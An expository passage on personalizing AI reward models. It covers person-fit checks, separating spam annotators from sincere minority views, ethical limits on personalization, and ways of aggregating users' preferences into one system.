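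Sinharay explains that when researchers use the same answers to locate a person and to test how well the model fits that person, the fit scores vary less than a standard normal distribution would, so the test flags too few people. A correction exists, but it assumes that the model has the right form.

The check can fail badly, as it would for the protesting Democrat who cast 100 party-line votes and five defections. At −1.0, the far left, the member's score is about −42. But the standard model places the member at about −0.35, where it predicts about five votes with the Republicans. The member cast exactly five, all on the roll calls where such votes were most likely. The score at that position is therefore +1.5, a better fit than average, and the check would not flag the member.

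Voteview's *Member Ideology* data include a simpler measure of fit, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to each member's votes. It would be 0.93 for the Democrat in the example, so it would not reveal a problem either.

Nobody seems to have tested person-fit checks on personalized reward models. Developers who tried them would do best to use choices that were not used to locate the user, and to treat a good score as weak evidence that the model fits the user.

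### Exception or minority view

Developers have to decide what to do with answers that fit a model poorly. One approach is to treat them as contamination. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) describes two common responses, removing the people who gave such answers or giving their data less weight. Either can make the estimates for everyone else more accurate. In a reward model, careless answers could distort the estimated positions of all outputs, and therefore those of all users.

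The sparse exceptions that moved Ocasio-Cortez to the left are a milder version of the same idea, since they discount individual votes and keep the rest of a member's record. They worked well because analysts wanted to know her general position, which a few unusual votes had obscured.

Unlike a model that scores legislators, an assistant has to predict unusual choices too, because the user will face similar ones again. Suppose a user's choices match the model's predictions on 90 of 100 pairs, and the other ten all concern grief, where this user wants plain information and most people want comfort. If the model treats those ten choices as exceptions, as the correction for extreme legislators does, it may estimate the user's general tastes more accurately, but it will discard a sincere preference and the assistant will keep offering comfort.

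Research on data labeling suggests that this danger is real. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several methods for removing spam annotators, who answer without reading, from datasets on subjective questions. Many methods identified spammers about equally well, but some were far more likely than others to remove sincere annotators who disagreed with the majority. With most methods, removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinion without identifying spammers more accurately.

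Spammers' answers were also often less random than sincere ones, because a spammer may click the same option every time, while a thoughtful person's answers vary with the question. Common person-fit measures are also weak at detecting this kind of spam. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* shows that l_z, one such measure, is most sensitive to random answers and less sensitive to patterns such as choosing the same option throughout.

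Defenders of filtering can reply that keeping every unusual answer also introduces errors. With only a handful of choices from each user, one misclick can move a user vector a long way, and shrinkage only partly prevents this. A developer who assumed that every unusual answer reflected a real preference would fit many assistants to mistakes.

Checking whether other people share an unusual view can sometimes distinguish it from noise. *NUTMEG* (2025) does this with groups of annotators, treating disagreement that a group shares as meaningful and scattered disagreement as probable spam. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values and were about as good for minority annotators as for the majority. Ordinary models could make competent people with a different view look incompetent.

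The method performed poorly when too few minority annotators had judged an item. As the rate of spam rose from zero to 25 percent, accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22 percent. The method also can't help a person whose preference nobody else shares. For that person, the best evidence is consistency, such as making ten surprising choices on one subject or giving the same answer when asked the question again.

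A developer could have the model ignore the ten choices about grief when it estimates the user's general position and still use them as an adjustment for that subject. This might avoid most of the conflict, but apparently no one has tested on reward models how often exception methods erase sincere preferences, or whether such adjustments would preserve them.

### Preferences a system should not follow

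An assistant should perhaps refuse to satisfy some preferences even when they are sincere. A user might consistently prefer answers that help them harass someone, or comforting but false medical advice. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) describes personalization as adapting to individuals "within ethical boundaries", and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* accepts that a widely shared notion of truth or safety can matter more than individual tastes.

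The case for limits on personalization is strongest when following a user's preference would harm other people, who have no say in the user's choices. It is weaker when only the user could be harmed, because adults usually decide for themselves how blunt, religious or risky they want advice to be.

The opposing worry is that whoever sets the limits will mistake unfamiliar preferences for harmful ones. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining people's preferences is neutral between values. It also cites evidence that models mispredict minority annotators even when they predict the majority well. Limits that excluded all unusual preferences would build that error into the system.

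Rarity is a poor guide to harm. Few users may want very long answers, though such a preference may be harmless, and many may have a taste for flattery that is bad for them. It therefore seems better to limit answers by their content than by how few users want them. Developers would also have to check that those limits still work after personalization, since personalizing a reward model can make it less accurate on safety tests even when users' preferences have nothing to do with safety.

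### One system for everybody

Even after locating users accurately, a developer still has to decide how a system should answer if it must give all of them the same answer. The system may have to do this because it can't identify its users, or because a shared standard matters more than personal taste.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under mild conditions, the only way to combine users' rewards that always gives a definite answer is a weighted sum, such as the average. Other rules can depend on features of the rewards that users' choices don't reveal. For example, one rule picks the output whose lowest reward from any user is highest. Suppose user 1 gives outputs A and B rewards of 2 and 0, while user 2 gives them 0 and 1. Adding 5 to both of a user's rewards changes none of that user's choices, but the rule then picks B if user 1's rewards are raised and A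 if user 2's are. The average favors A in either case.

This result does not rule out training a model to be more accurate for the worst-served users. Accuracy is measured by comparing predictions with actual choices, so it does not depend on the zero point of anyone's reward scale. The theorem is about how developers use the rewards once they have them. It also allows unequal weights, and the paper accepts that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

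Even the right average can leave people badly served. In an example from the paper, three equally common types of user read summaries:

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries tie for the highest average, but standard training on anonymous choices favors medium ones, which win about 50.3 percent of comparisons against either alternative. Only type C likes medium summaries best, and only slightly. Maximizing the average instead would give either type A or type B what it wants and the other nothing. Even if a value space located all three types perfectly, a single summary would still disappoint some users.

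Finding the average also requires knowing who made which choices. The paper considers direct alignment, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Suppose every pair has a judgment from each type of user. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a user picks output A over output B are e^d, where d is A's lead in reward. For two users, the odds of both picking A rather than both picking B are

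e^(d₁) × e^(d₂) = e^(d₁ + d₂).

Unanimous choices therefore reveal the sum of the leads, and so their average. If the leads are 3 and −1, unanimous choices favor A by about 7.4 to 1.

The paper proves that, with more than three types of user, any direct method of this kind that reliably finds the best average must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Only those comparisons show how a minority's view differs. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average the results, which uses all the data but requires more resources. Personalized reward models can therefore be useful even to a developer building one system for everybody.

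A system can also offer several answers and let users pick. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how often a user would like at least one of k answers as much as the answer from any rival system that offers only one. They prove that the best possible guarantee is k/(k + 1), which is one half with one answer and two-thirds with two. Standard methods may not benefit from extra answers, because they can produce the majority's favorite every time.

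The guarantee also gives very small groups little protection. A system that gives k answers to each prompt can meet the guarantee without ever producing a group's favorite answer, unless the group makes up more than 1/(k + 1) of users. For a group of 2 percent to exceed that threshold, the system would have to give 50 answers to every prompt.
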